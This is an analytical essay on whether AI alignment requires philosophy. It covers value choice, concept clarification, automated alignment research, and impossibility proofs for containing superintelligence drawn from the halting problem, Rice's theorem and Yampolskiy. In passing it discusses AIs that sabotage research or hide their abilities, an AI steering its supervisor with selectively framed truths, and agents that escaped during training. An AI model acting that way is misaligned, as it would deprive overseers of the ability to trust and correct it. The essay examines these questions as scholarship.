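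The claim that philosophy cannot be skipped can mean three different things. Suppose a bank wants an AI to advise its elderly customers. Somebody has to decide what the adviser should aim at, including whether it should help a widow who wants to give all her savings to a television preacher. Somebody also has to clarify the concepts in its rules. If it must not manipulate customers, the bank needs to know whether an accurate but frightening graph counts as manipulation. Finally, the adviser may have to do philosophy itself when it meets a case that nobody at the bank imagined. In ten years the widow might leave her affairs to a thousand software agents, each with a slightly different idea of what she wants, and the adviser would have to work out which of them can consent for her.

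People can accept one of these claims without the others. A politician may agree that somebody must choose the aim but think parliament can do it without philosophers. An engineer may want a precise definition of manipulation for a machine that never reasons about ethics. The claim that AIs must themselves reason well about philosophy is the most demanding, and if it is true, AI safety looks least like any existing kind of engineering.

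### Deciding what to aim at

Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, editors of the American journal The New Atlantis, argued in *The Problem with "Friendly" Artificial Intelligence* (2011) that nobody will ever be able to guarantee a Friendly machine. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A Friendly machine has to choose good outcomes over bad ones.
2. It can do this reliably only if it can predict what its actions will lead to, and if people are certain, and agree, about how much each outcome is worth.
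3. Faster computers and better software may improve the predictions, but they won't make people certain or bring them to agree.

The second premise is the weakest. Doctors and judges make decisions without certainty or consensus about values, and some of them decide well. A machine could do the same by avoiding whatever might be terrible. Suppose it gives a 70 per cent chance to a moral view on which plan A is slightly better than plan B, and a 30 per cent chance to a view on which plan A is an atrocity. It can choose plan B without determining which view is right, but it has to compare "slightly better" on one view with "an atrocity" on the other, and philosophers have no agreed scale for such comparisons. Keiper and Schulman therefore have a good case that the designers of a Friendly machine will need a moral assumption somewhere, and that more computing power won't supply one, but they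 haven't shown that such a machine is impossible.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, took moral disagreement as his starting point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He pointed out that "aligned" could refer to a person's instructions, intentions, actual choices, better-informed preferences, interests or values. These can all differ, as when a man tells his AI to order cigarettes. He intends to calm down before an interview and has bought a packet every day for years, but he would prefer to quit if he fully understood the risks, and quitting would improve his health. An AI that refuses the order is aligned with some of these and not others, so a developer who promises an "aligned" assistant still has to specify what it will be aligned with.

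Gabriel also argued that engineers cannot build the machine first and let other people pick its values later. A system that learns by maximising a total score suits moral theories that add up benefits better than theories that forbid some acts whatever their benefits. He also argued that people will go on disagreeing about morality, that nobody is entitled to impose one moral outlook on everybody else, and that there are principles for AI that people with different outlooks could all accept as fair. He concluded that designers should look for those principles instead of trying to find the true morality. He suggested looking for them in values that many cultures already share, such as human rights, asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, or combining everyone's views by something like a vote.

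Gabriel's argument depends most on the premise that such principles exist, which is also the easiest premise to doubt. When a patient asks a doctor for a lethal injection, both sides of the dispute believe in human rights, but one appeals to a right to life and the other to a right to decide. People who did not know whether they would be the patient or the doctor might still think the injection was murder, because their objection never depended on who they were. A vote would settle the dispute, but somebody would first have to decide who votes and on what question. Gabriel can reply that democracies already live with decisions that many citizens think are wrong. That is partly because those citizens can campaign to reverse the decisions, so his proposal works better for an AI whose values people can still change.

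### Clarifying the concepts

Machine learning has weakened what long seemed a good reason to think that designers would need exact definitions of words such as "harm". Programmers like to say that you don't understand a task until you can teach a computer to do it, because people explaining something to one another skip steps without noticing, and a program fails at the first skipped step. But networks learned to recognise cats without anyone first writing down a definition of a cat, and language models use the word "harm" sensibly in most conversations.

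In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, describes much of philosophy as extending concepts from familiar cases to strange ones. For example, philosophers once analysed knowledge as justified true belief. But a man who looks at a stopped clock at the one moment when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time, and most people would deny that he knows the time. Philosophers must then either change the analysis or reject the intuition. Carlsmith compares extending a concept this way to a neural network receiving inputs unlike those in its training.

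Researchers already face this problem with intention. A model that gives a false answer may be mistaken, playing a part, or trying to deceive the person who asked, and its words could be the same in each case. Investigators would ask what a human suspect believed and wanted, but nobody has established when a network has beliefs or wants in the relevant sense. Two teams can therefore run the same test for deception and disagree about what they found.

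In his commentary on Yudkowsky, Colin Allen called the advice unusable and complained that Yudkowsky skipped straight to a time when the AI is already superhuman, without explaining how it got there. Allen argued that different kinds of machine will go wrong in different ways, philosophically as well as technically. A machine that reasons explicitly from principles carries different risks from one whose behaviour emerges from many small processes, and a descendant of self-driving cars carries different risks from a descendant of military robots. In 2012 nobody knew which kind would come first, so general warnings about philosophical failure could not help anyone decide where to begin.

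Allen's premise that philosophical mistakes depend so much on the kind of machine is doubtful, though it is more convincing about concepts than about aims. Yudkowsky's communist programmer would mistake a means for an end whether he wrote rules or trained a network. With a concept such as harm, for example, a machine that follows explicit rules will go wrong where its definition is wrong, while a network that learns from examples may go wrong in any case that falls between its examples. People can therefore argue about aims years in advance, but they will probably have to clarify concepts alongside the engineers.

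### Machines that have to do philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currencies, has argued for more than a decade that AIs themselves must be good at philosophy. In 2013, in the discussion under his essay on Friendliness, he objected to the phrase "AI control problem", which other researchers had begun to use. He wrote that people could control an AI perfectly and still do great harm with it, because most people aren't very altruistic or rational. He also thought the word "control" made the problem sound like aircraft flight control, which engineers improved step by step. He believed most of the difficulty was philosophical and worried that people would overestimate how much extra money and staff could speed up the work.

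The researcher Dai was writing to suggested that if a few dozen people could solve AI safety in fifty years, a few hundred AIs that were only slightly superhuman but ran 1,200 times as fast could do it in under a month. (At that speed, fifty years of thinking takes about fifteen days.) People would give the AIs small problems with answers that are easy to check, such as finding a computer-verifiable proof of a lemma. Dai replied that this seemed to leave the philosophical parts to humans. If humans left more of the work to the machines, they could hardly supervise fifty years of it in a month. He also expected such machines to be better at making AI more powerful than at making it Friendly.

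Dai explained why philosophy might be special in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019). Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people make progress in it. Dai regards philosophy as what people do when they have a question and no established method for answering it. It seems to work on almost any subject, but very slowly. A proof ends a debate in mathematics, but in philosophy somebody can always produce another counterargument. He compares philosophers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical computer that can go back and change its earlier output. The computer has solved a problem once it stops making changes and the final output is correct, but nobody watching can tell whether it has stopped for good.

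A developer might hope to copy this process by training a network on what philosophers write. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities. People propose new ideas and arguments, evaluate existing ones, and change how they do both as they learn. He thinks a network might learn to evaluate arguments, but it would have few examples of really new ideas to learn from, and training data can't record the gradual change in a thinker's outlook. The developer could use only the evaluator and have a computer search for the arguments it rates most highly. Dai doesn't see how anyone could be confident that this would end well. If the evaluator gives high ratings to any clever nonsense, the search is likely to find it.

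One reader of the essay replied that noticing an unfamiliar problem takes no special ability. If a coin lands heads a thousand times and then lands tails, an ordinary statistical reasoner becomes less certain and starts to explore. That is a fair account of confusion, but the reasoner can learn more by tossing the coin again, while someone who wonders whether insects matter morally has no such experiment to run. Another reader proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them once they rated one another's answers acceptable. Dai objected that the models might all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

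Dai's other argument is about feedback. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* compares philosophy with the hands in computer-generated pictures, which for years had too many fingers. Good examples of both were scarce in the training data. People can photograph more hands, and anyone can spot a sixth finger, but nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, and experts disagree about which philosophy is good. Dai later added that the hands had improved a lot. His argument predicted this, though a lack of improvement would not have been evidence against it.

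A critic in the same discussion found the worry exaggerated. The critic argued that people wouldn't employ AIs as mathematicians if the AIs were bad at mathematics, so they would have no reason to give power to AIs that were bad at philosophy. If people couldn't tell good philosophy from bad, that was one case of a general problem, since an AI might also propose bad economic policies that look good. Dai replied that a country can probably recover from a bad economic policy. He was more afraid of mistakes that people could not undo, for instance if a government or a religious movement used AI to make its present values permanent. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the danger depend on whether somebody could make values permanent, which is a question about technology and politics as much as philosophy.

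In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Dai calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and politicians can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow an AI's release until it is solved. Suppose a company will release a powerful model as soon as researchers stop the model from giving out weapon recipes, which would normally take two years. Nobody in charge has noticed a philosophical problem that will take ten years to solve. If the researchers fix the recipe problem in one year, the company will release the model a year earlier, leaving a year less to work on the philosophical problem. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do no good, or even do harm, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

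This conclusion holds only if leaders would hold back a model because of problems they understand. One commenter doubted that they do, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". OpenAI's interruption of its training in 2026 is evidence that they do, though it came after its agents had escaped. If leaders usually release models regardless, fixing the weapon recipes prevents some harm without hastening the release. Dai also records the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's objection that people may have to solve legible problems in present models to learn how to solve the obscure ones.

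Several readers asked for examples, and Dai answered with a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. After writing it, he found it hard not to feel some hopelessness about explaining so many problems to the people in charge. One source of hope was that future AI advisers might understand the problems. But many of them are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy, and he counts that need among the problems that few people see.

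### Passing the question to someone else

Many researchers accept that there are hard philosophical questions but deny that anyone must answer them before building a powerful AI. One way to postpone them is to have the machine work out what an idealised humanity would want, as in CEV. The designers then need a theory of idealisation instead of a theory of the good. Carlsmith uses the example of medical experiments on pigs. People could extend their present moral views to a verdict on these experiments in more than one way, and he doubts that any single way is the correct one. Different people might also extend the same views differently, even after long reflection. Dai thinks finding the right way to reflect would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with it.

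People also couldn't easily check the result. Suppose the machine reports that a man's deepest wish is something he sincerely denies wanting. He can't tell whether the report is right or the machine has a fault. To trust the machine over the man, its designers must assume that his idealised self has authority over his actual self, a philosophical position that many people reject.

A more popular plan is to build only AIs that follow instructions and accept correction, and to let people work on philosophy afterwards for as long as they like. Carlsmith broadly favours this. He thinks some writers on alignment have confused making AI safe with guaranteeing a good future. A machine that kills people, copies itself to other computers or lies about its motives is misbehaving on almost any view, so nobody needs subtle philosophy to forbid those things. A concept such as honesty can also be imperfect,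 as long as it holds up under the pressure a particular machine puts on it. A machine that tries to be honest puts less pressure on the concept than one that tries to be as honest as possible. People already get by despite being wrong about many philosophical questions.

But he makes an exception for manipulation. Correction protects people only if the corrections are their own. Suppose a very capable AI needs a decision from its supervisor. It can predict that she'll say yes if it describes the plan one way and no if it describes it another way, and both descriptions are true. It can't settle this by asking her which description is fair, because its wording of that question could also steer her answer. It needs an account of the difference between informing her and steering her, which philosophers haven't worked out even for human salesmen. Building correctable machines therefore postpones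 most of ethics but requires at least this part early.

It also leaves open who gives the corrections. A commenter on Dai's essay about legible problems worried that even if an AI had the right answers, the public might insist on replacing them with wrong ones. He suggested using a validated test to search the world for philosophical talent, and isolating the top scorers from public pressure. Later he proposed forming twenty groups of philosophers, choosing one at random, and acting on its conclusions only after thirty years. The delay and the lottery might keep the philosophers honest. However, he would validate the test by checking that it ranked known philosophers in the same order as outside assessors did, so the scheme assumes that somebody can already recognise good philosophy.

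That leaves politics, which is how people usually settle disputes about values. *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, raises the question of whether a good future requires people to agree on philosophy or only well-designed institutions. Institutions have a strong record of managing disagreement. Catholics and Protestants in Europe, for example, stopped fighting wars over doctrine without settling the doctrine. But anyone who leaves values to politics still has to assume an answer about who takes part. Animals, people not yet born and perhaps some AIs will be affected but have no vote, and anyone who excludes them takes a position on whether they matter. Politics also works by persuasion, so manipulation is a problem here too, with millions of voters as targets instead of one supervisor.

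These replies reduce how much philosophy has to come first. Dai's broad claim, that a good future depends on right answers to many hard questions, may be true even if nobody needs the answers soon. Carlsmith writes that people have to take the next few steps well but don't need to know the whole path. Questions remain urgent if they affect whether people can still change course later, and questions about manipulation are the clearest example.

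### Automating work that nobody can easily check

If some philosophy has to be ready early and philosophers are slow, an obvious idea is to have AIs do it. Carlsmith examines this plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He wants AIs that can safely do every kind of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such an AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the AI researcher and then have its help with the rest.

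The difficulty is in judging the machine's work, and Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how people judge them. Some research aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test, and anyone can see whether it went up. In what he calls normal science, reviewers ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes and whether the mathematics is correct. In conceptual research, reviewers can't rely on experiments or proofs and must judge the work by "just thinking about it". He includes philosophy in this last category, along with forecasts of the distant future and some political argument, and admits that people have a much weaker record of agreement and progress in these subjects.

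Much alignment research is normal science, so Carlsmith would automate that part first. The automated scientists could then develop better ways to judge conceptual work. Some methods would assess the output itself, for example by using one AI to help people find flaws in another's argument. He doubts that this would work in every case, since it seems hard to help average online workers judge new string theory research. Other methods would assess the process that produced the output. If researchers learn how a model's behaviour on tasks they can check predicts its behaviour on tasks they can't, they may come to trust its philosophy without being able to verify each conclusion.

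The plan can fail if the AIs are working against their developers, because they could sabotage the research or hide how good they are at it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can also fail when the AIs have no such intention. Before releasing a very powerful AI, developers would want an overall assessment of how dangerous it is. They can't put the AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to measure something else, such as honesty, and argue that it is a good substitute. The paper classes this assessment, along with choosing which lines of research to fund, as a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", one with no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

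Suppose automated researchers write a hundred studies that all measure honesty by whether a model's answers match its written reasoning. If written reasoning can mislead, all hundred studies share the same systematic error, and a reviewer who sees them agree will become more confident when she shouldn't. Developers could test their reviewers by planting errors in the research, as Anthropic's researchers planted a fault in a model, but they can plant only the errors they have thought of.

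A LessWrong reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* criticized the division itself, arguing that Carlsmith had missed how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. Biologists, for example, have to decide what they are measuring before they can measure it. If the reader is right, automated scientists would need some of the conceptual skill they were supposed to help produce. The plan could still work, because human scientists also develop concepts and experiments together, but its first stage would be harder than it looks.

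Others are more hopeful that machines can learn philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance at about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. He argues that humans acquired some philosophical knowledge as a by-product of general intelligence, though evolution never selected for it, and that machines might do the same. He describes a method in which philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works if people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce, which seems true of readers of great philosophers. The same may not hold for every generation of AIs, and Forethought's interviewer Fin Moorhouse doubts that the method works as well as it needs to.

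The ladder also has a problem that Bentham's Bulldog recognises. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and still disagree, so grading for skill would never show which was right. He prefers Carl Shulman's plan, in which developers train several AIs with different rules for forming beliefs, such as how much weight to give intuitions or simplicity. They see which rules do best on questions with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics or forecasting, and then trust those rules on philosophy. Success at forecasting is evidence of good judgement, but forecasters get no practice in weighing a moral intuition against a simple theory, and Dai would be surprised if methods that suit science suited philosophy equally well.

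By 2026 Carlsmith expected sufficiently advanced AIs to be able to do philosophy the way humans would want. He was more concerned about whether they would be disposed to do it that way. If training had rewarded answers that merely pleased the graders, better philosophical ability would not remove the tendency to give such answers, and might make them harder to fault.

Timing may matter more than any of these difficulties. Progress in making AI more capable can often be measured by a score, so machines may learn to do that work before they can do conceptual research. Carlsmith agreed in the LessWrong discussion that this was very possible. He therefore thinks it is extremely important for developers to hold back on capabilities even if automated alignment research succeeds, and he worries that the least cautious developers won't.

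## Whether the problem can be solved at all

Carlsmith's plan to automate alignment research assumes that the research can succeed. Several computer scientists have argued that it can't, and some say they have proved it. Yudkowsky expects a similar outcome even though he thinks a solution exists, because he doubts that people will find it soon enough.

### Four meanings of "solvable"

People who call AI safety unsolvable can mean that no safe design exists, that nobody could find one, that nobody could verify it, or that nobody could do all this in time. Similarly, a doctor who calls a disease incurable may mean that no compound would cure it, or that chemists couldn't find the right one, show that it works, or do both before the patient dies.

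If no safe design exists, the other three questions don't arise. But if nobody can verify designs, a safe one may still exist, and somebody might even build it by luck. A regulator who must judge whatever anyone submits would like a verification method that works for every possible design, but a developer can choose what to build, so she needs only one design that she can check.

Verifying safety is harder than verifying ability. A single success shows that a system can do something, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that safety researchers must show what a system will not do, even when someone tries to make it misbehave. If a system passes 99.9 per cent of its tests, researchers learn more from the 0.1 per cent it failed than from the rest.

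In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that nobody was entitled to say that a safe design is impossible, because the claim covers every possible mind, including human minds, and some humans are nice and wish they were nicer. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes this argument but reaches the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky's example refutes the claim that no mind can be kind. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has seen a kind person with that much power, and power has corrupted many people. Yudkowsky had addressed this concern in 2001. He thought humans abuse power because they evolved to, and that a machine need not share the tendency. His answer makes a safe design plausible, but it doesn't show that one exists.

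Some people go further and expect any truly rational machine to be good. The researcher András Kornai wrote in 2014 that the logic of such machines would compel them to behave morally. If he were right, developers would have little left to solve. But a machine can reason perfectly about how to reach a goal without finding any reason to change it, as in Yudkowsky's example of a machine with three supergoals.

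### Whether people could find a design

In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that whether Friendly AI was feasible depended on finding an architecture that could recover from its programmers' mistakes. He thought the problem might be impossible under some very conservative assumptions, such as that a very stupid program starts to improve itself. He wasn't sure that any amount of programming or training could give such a program mental structures that would survive until it surpassed humans. He also thought evolving a population of AIs would make Friendliness substantially harder to achieve.

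Whether the problem is solvable depends on what kind of AI people start from. Paul Christiano once wrote that MIRI considered the problem probably impossible for "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built with roughly existing methods. MIRI could consistently hold this view and still believe that a safe design exists, because that design might be a different kind of machine from the ones companies are building.

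Christiano was more hopeful. He thought people usually either solve a clean algorithmic problem within ten years or prove it impossible, so early failures are little evidence of how hard it is. If the clean versions of alignment turned out to be impossible, he expected a messier problem that would take more work but consist mostly of many fairly easy tasks. His rule of thumb applies less well to the philosophical parts of alignment, which nobody has yet turned into clean algorithmic problems.

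According to an archived Wikipedia article on friendly AI, Goertzel believed that nobody could create a friendly AI with current human knowledge. In 2012 he discussed building an "AI Nanny" instead, with mildly superhuman intelligence and powers of surveillance, to protect humanity and delay other AIs until people had solved the safety problems. Researchers would first have to make the Nanny itself safe. That may be easier than making a superintelligence safe, because the Nanny would be less capable, but even a mildly superhuman machine that watches everybody could do great harm.

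### The argument from the halting problem

The best-known argument that the problem cannot be solved concerns verification. It starts from the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether a program will finish or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose somebody had such a checker. She could use it to write a contrary program, which takes any program's code and uses the checker to determine whether that program would finish when given its own code as input. The contrary program runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When she gives the contrary program its own code, it does the opposite of the checker's answer, so the checker is wrong. Computer scientists call a problem *undecidable* if no program can answer every case of it correctly.

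Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this result to dangerous machines. A journal published their paper in 2021. Their proof has five steps:

1. Suppose a program called Harm can decide, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone. If T finishes, HaltHarm then does something that harms people.
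3. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes on I, and otherwise it harms nobody.
4. Harm's answer about HaltHarm therefore also reveals whether T finishes on I.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So Harm can't exist.

This proof is valid, and it answers the regulator's version of the verification question. No program can correctly determine, for every other program, whether it is harmful. The proof doesn't involve intelligence, and it applies equally to the computers of the 1950s.

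Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They reached this conclusion by assuming that such a machine could simulate any program on any input, and that its language included at least one operation that harms people. They also defined a machine as "containable" only if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and otherwise lets it act.

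That definition requires the control strategy to block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. A strategy that blocked every action would therefore fail the test, even though it would keep everyone safe. The theorem doesn't rule out a cautious strategy that allows only actions that can be shown to be harmless. Such a strategy makes the machine less useful, and the theorem doesn't establish how much less.

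The proof also assumes that T can run for an unlimited time. If HaltHarm had to stop running T after an hour, a checker could find out what HaltHarm would do by running T in isolation for an hour. Real computers also have limited memory, so a program that never finishes must eventually repeat an earlier state, which makes the problem decidable in principle. Solving it can still be far beyond any computer, because even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466.

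### Rice's theorem

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice generalised Turing's result in 1953. He proved that, for any *non-trivial semantic* property, no program can decide for every program whether that program has the property. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

The proof uses the same trick as HaltHarm. It starts with a property that a program which never answers doesn't have, and a program G that does have it. (If a program that never answers has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) To learn whether T finishes on I, we write a new program that runs T on I, ignores the result, and then behaves like G. If T finishes, the new program has the property. If T runs forever, the new program never answers, so it doesn't have the property. Anyone who could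 test every program for the property could therefore solve the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues described Rice's theorem as applying to any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, the idealised computer in Turing's proof. That is too broad, because the theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text. A checker can count a program's lines or confirm that it contains no instruction for using the network. Such facts about the text sometimes guarantee something about behaviour. For example, a program with no means of sending email won't send any. Much practical security depends on guarantees of this kind.

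An undecidable problem may still have many easy cases. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) notes that any algorithm for the halting problem must fail on infinitely many cases but may answer correctly on others. A developer can therefore look for a design that people can check.

### A program that people can check

Yampolskiy himself writes that people can verify the source code of a program that only plays noughts and crosses, and that this program is in every sense controllable and safe. Each of the board's nine squares can be empty or hold one of two marks, so there are at most 3^9, or 19,683, positions. A computer can check the program's response to every one of them.

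A proof can also cover infinitely many inputs. Suppose doctors have established that a patient can safely receive a drug at any rate from 0 to 5 millilitres an hour. A small program reads the rate a nurse types in. If the number is above 5, the program sets the pump to 5. If the nurse types a number below 0, or something that isn't a number, it sets the pump to 0. Otherwise it uses the number she typed. One of these three cases applies to anything she types. The rate is between 0 and 5 in all three, which completes the proof that the program never sets an unsafe rate.

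The proof still holds if a complicated program replaces the nurse, even if nobody can tell what that program will suggest or whether it will ever finish. The small program waits one second for a suggestion and sets the pump to 0 if none arrives. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but the pump's designer doesn't need one.

The proof holds only if the doctors are right about the safe range and the complicated program has no other way of affecting the patient. A superintelligence that could talk to the nurse might persuade her to change the limit. Theorems about programs can't establish either condition, so designers still need an accurate description of the world and of what counts as harm.

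Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this kind of reply. They accepted that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argued that this can't help with superintelligence. They said people will want such a machine to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, so it will need powerful sensors, the whole state of the world as input, and a language in which it can express any computation. The point about language is weak, because researchers proved the seL4 kernel correct in 2009 even though it is written mostly in C, a general-purpose language in which people also write programs that nobody can verify. The point about usefulness is better, because a vaccine design can't be reduced to a number between 0 and 5, and nobody has a precise definition of a harmless one. But that point concerns how much usefulness people would have to give up for a proof, and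 computability theory can't be used to work that out.

They also compared the problem to finding *busy beavers*. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most marks of any machine with the same number of states that starts with a blank tape and eventually stops. When they wrote, nobody knew the answer for five states. The best machine known left 4,098 marks after 47,176,870 steps, but there were about 40 others that people believed would run forever but hadn't proved would do so. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals proved, with a computer checking the proof, that the best known machine was a busy beaver. The five-state case was solved even though the general problem is undecidable, but that doesn't guarantee that the six-state case, which is still open, can be solved.

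Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that people already run billions of programs without proof that any of them is safe. Nobody can prove that opening an app won't start a nuclear war, but people have good practical reasons to believe it won't. They doubted that this "practical safety" would extend to superintelligence, because systems that learn are harder to predict. That is a reasonable judgment about learning systems, but the theorem doesn't support it.

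### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy makes a broader claim than Alfonseca and colleagues. He asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and answers that it can't. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because technology will eventually force people to face it and they will get only one chance.

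He begins with the burden of proof, writing that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in solving it, but that nobody has shown that people can control such a machine, even in principle. It is fair to demand this evidence from a company that promises control, but the demand is too strict as a rule for research. Mathematicians work on many problems without knowing whether they have solutions, and they often discover that a problem is unsolvable by trying to solve it.

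His main argument distinguishes four kinds of control, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop:

- Under *explicit* control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under *aligned* control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym, because it has decided that the passenger needs exercise.

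Yampolskiy argues that people cannot have both control and safety, because they may give dangerous orders if they control an AI and have no control if the AI is in charge. But his own examples suggest that control comes in degrees. Under what he calls implicit control, a passenger who tells a car to stop still decides that it will stop, and the car decides only where. People could similarly choose what an AI works on while it refuses a short list of catastrophic orders, which would make them much safer and reduce their control only slightly.

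Yampolskiy would reply that partial safety isn't enough when extinction is possible. He concludes that people can hope for safer AI but never for AI that is "100% Safe", and that anything less is inadequate. This is stricter than Yudkowsky's 2001 standard, which required only that the extra risk be small compared with that of other planetary disasters. Under Yampolskiy's standard, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is no better than an even chance. Someone who finds the first risk acceptable can agree with everything he says about certainty and still think the problem can be solved.

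One of Yampolskiy's arguments for uncontrollability uses the order "Disobey!" A machine that obeys this order has disobeyed, and one that disobeys has obeyed, so nobody can have perfect explicit control over it. A soldier couldn't carry out the order either, but armies still control soldiers well enough to rely on them. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) acknowledge this weakness in *Impossibility Results in AI*. They say the proof of uncontrollability holds under "degenerate conditions" and applies equally to humans, and even to self-control. They leave open whether implicit, aligned and delegated control are possible.

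Their survey sorts impossibility results into five kinds by the mechanism that produces them. An example of each kind shows what that kind rules out and what it leaves open.

| Kind of limit | Example | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rice's theorem | A checker that is right about every program | Proofs about chosen programs |
| Indistinguishability | A man who loses at chess may have played badly to win or skilfully to lose | Learning what people want from behaviour alone | Learning it with added assumptions about how people plan |
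| Induction | Averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well | A method that is best at everything | Methods suited to the regularities of the real world |
| Trade-offs | Arrow's theorem about voting | A voting rule with every desirable property | Rules that give up one of the properties |
| Intractability | Problems whose solution time grows explosively | Exact answers to every large case | Small cases and approximate answers |

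The chess player's case concerns discovery more than verification. A machine that watches him can't work out his goal unless its designers supply an assumption about how well he plays, and a wrong assumption may give it the wrong goal. The survey also lists a proof that no one can solve the problem of corrupted rewards without simplifying assumptions, but adds that cross-checking the rewards can avoid the problem in some conditions. These results identify assumptions that designers will have to make, but they don't rule out a safe design.

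Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that nobody can ever prove a system 100 per cent safe, partly because people don't know the axioms of the physical world. They add that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and ask how much is enough. This conclusion is much weaker than "uncontrollable", and Yampolskiy published both within about a year.

Yudkowsky once said that a proof that the problem can't be solved would have to show one of two things: either an AI can't modify itself many times while keeping a low total probability that its goals will change, or programmers can't reliably tie its decisions to the results they intend. Proving that the probability can never be exactly zero wouldn't be enough, because he had asked only for a low one.

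### Newer claims from undecidability

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims to prove that, "under general conditions", any impossibility result for perfect safety also holds when people accept a small rate of error. It describes its five lines of proof as "airtight".

The claim can't hold for every system. If a program always finishes and receives its inputs at random from a known source, enough runs without a failure are good evidence that it rarely fails, though they can't show that it never does. The theorem's conditions must exclude this case, so anyone who applies the theorem to a real AI first has to show that the AI meets those conditions. Some AIs might meet them, since hostile users don't choose inputs at random and a model may recognise a test.

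In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue from Rice's theorem that nobody can check whether an arbitrary finished model is aligned. They therefore want developers to guarantee alignment through the architecture, and they would require every model to halt within a limited number of steps. Verification would then fall to developers instead of regulators. The halting requirement makes checking easier, but it doesn't make a model safe, because the model can still do harm before it halts.

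In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that the rule doesn't go far enough. He accepts that people can in principle check any one finite system, although this may take impossibly long. But a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can establish whether a property holds across all possible finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita says this should concern even a company that runs only one system, because an AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of the others.

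He uses chess to illustrate how hard it is to check even one finite system. The game has about 10^44 positions, too many for any computer to examine. But the difficulty depends on what people want to prove. Nobody can prove that a chess program always finds the best move, while a programmer could fairly easily prove that it never makes an illegal one. A useful safety property might be as hard to prove as the first or as easy as the second.

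His main new result is about self-modification, which he represents as a rule that turns each program into its successor. He proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule will preserve the property that counts as safety. He infers that people can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and by his definition such a system is no longer general.

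The theorem assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, but a designer can try to choose a rule that never does. Suppose the drug pump's complicated program rewrites itself every night but can't alter the small program that enforces the limit. The system may behave differently every day, but the same short proof covers every version. The theorem also assumes that if two programs behave identically, their successors do too. That is an odd assumption about a machine that rewrites its own code, since programs that behave alike can be written quite differently.

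Gumbau Mezquita could answer that the pump isn't a general AI because it can't remove its own limit. That definition of "general" is consistent, but then the conclusion is only that nobody can certify a machine with unrestricted freedom to change itself. Designers could build a machine without that freedom. Engineers would have to determine whether the restricted machine would be capable enough to satisfy its owners, and whether a superintelligence would find a way around the restriction. A designer who wants the machine to approve changes to its own reasoning would also face Löb's obstacle.

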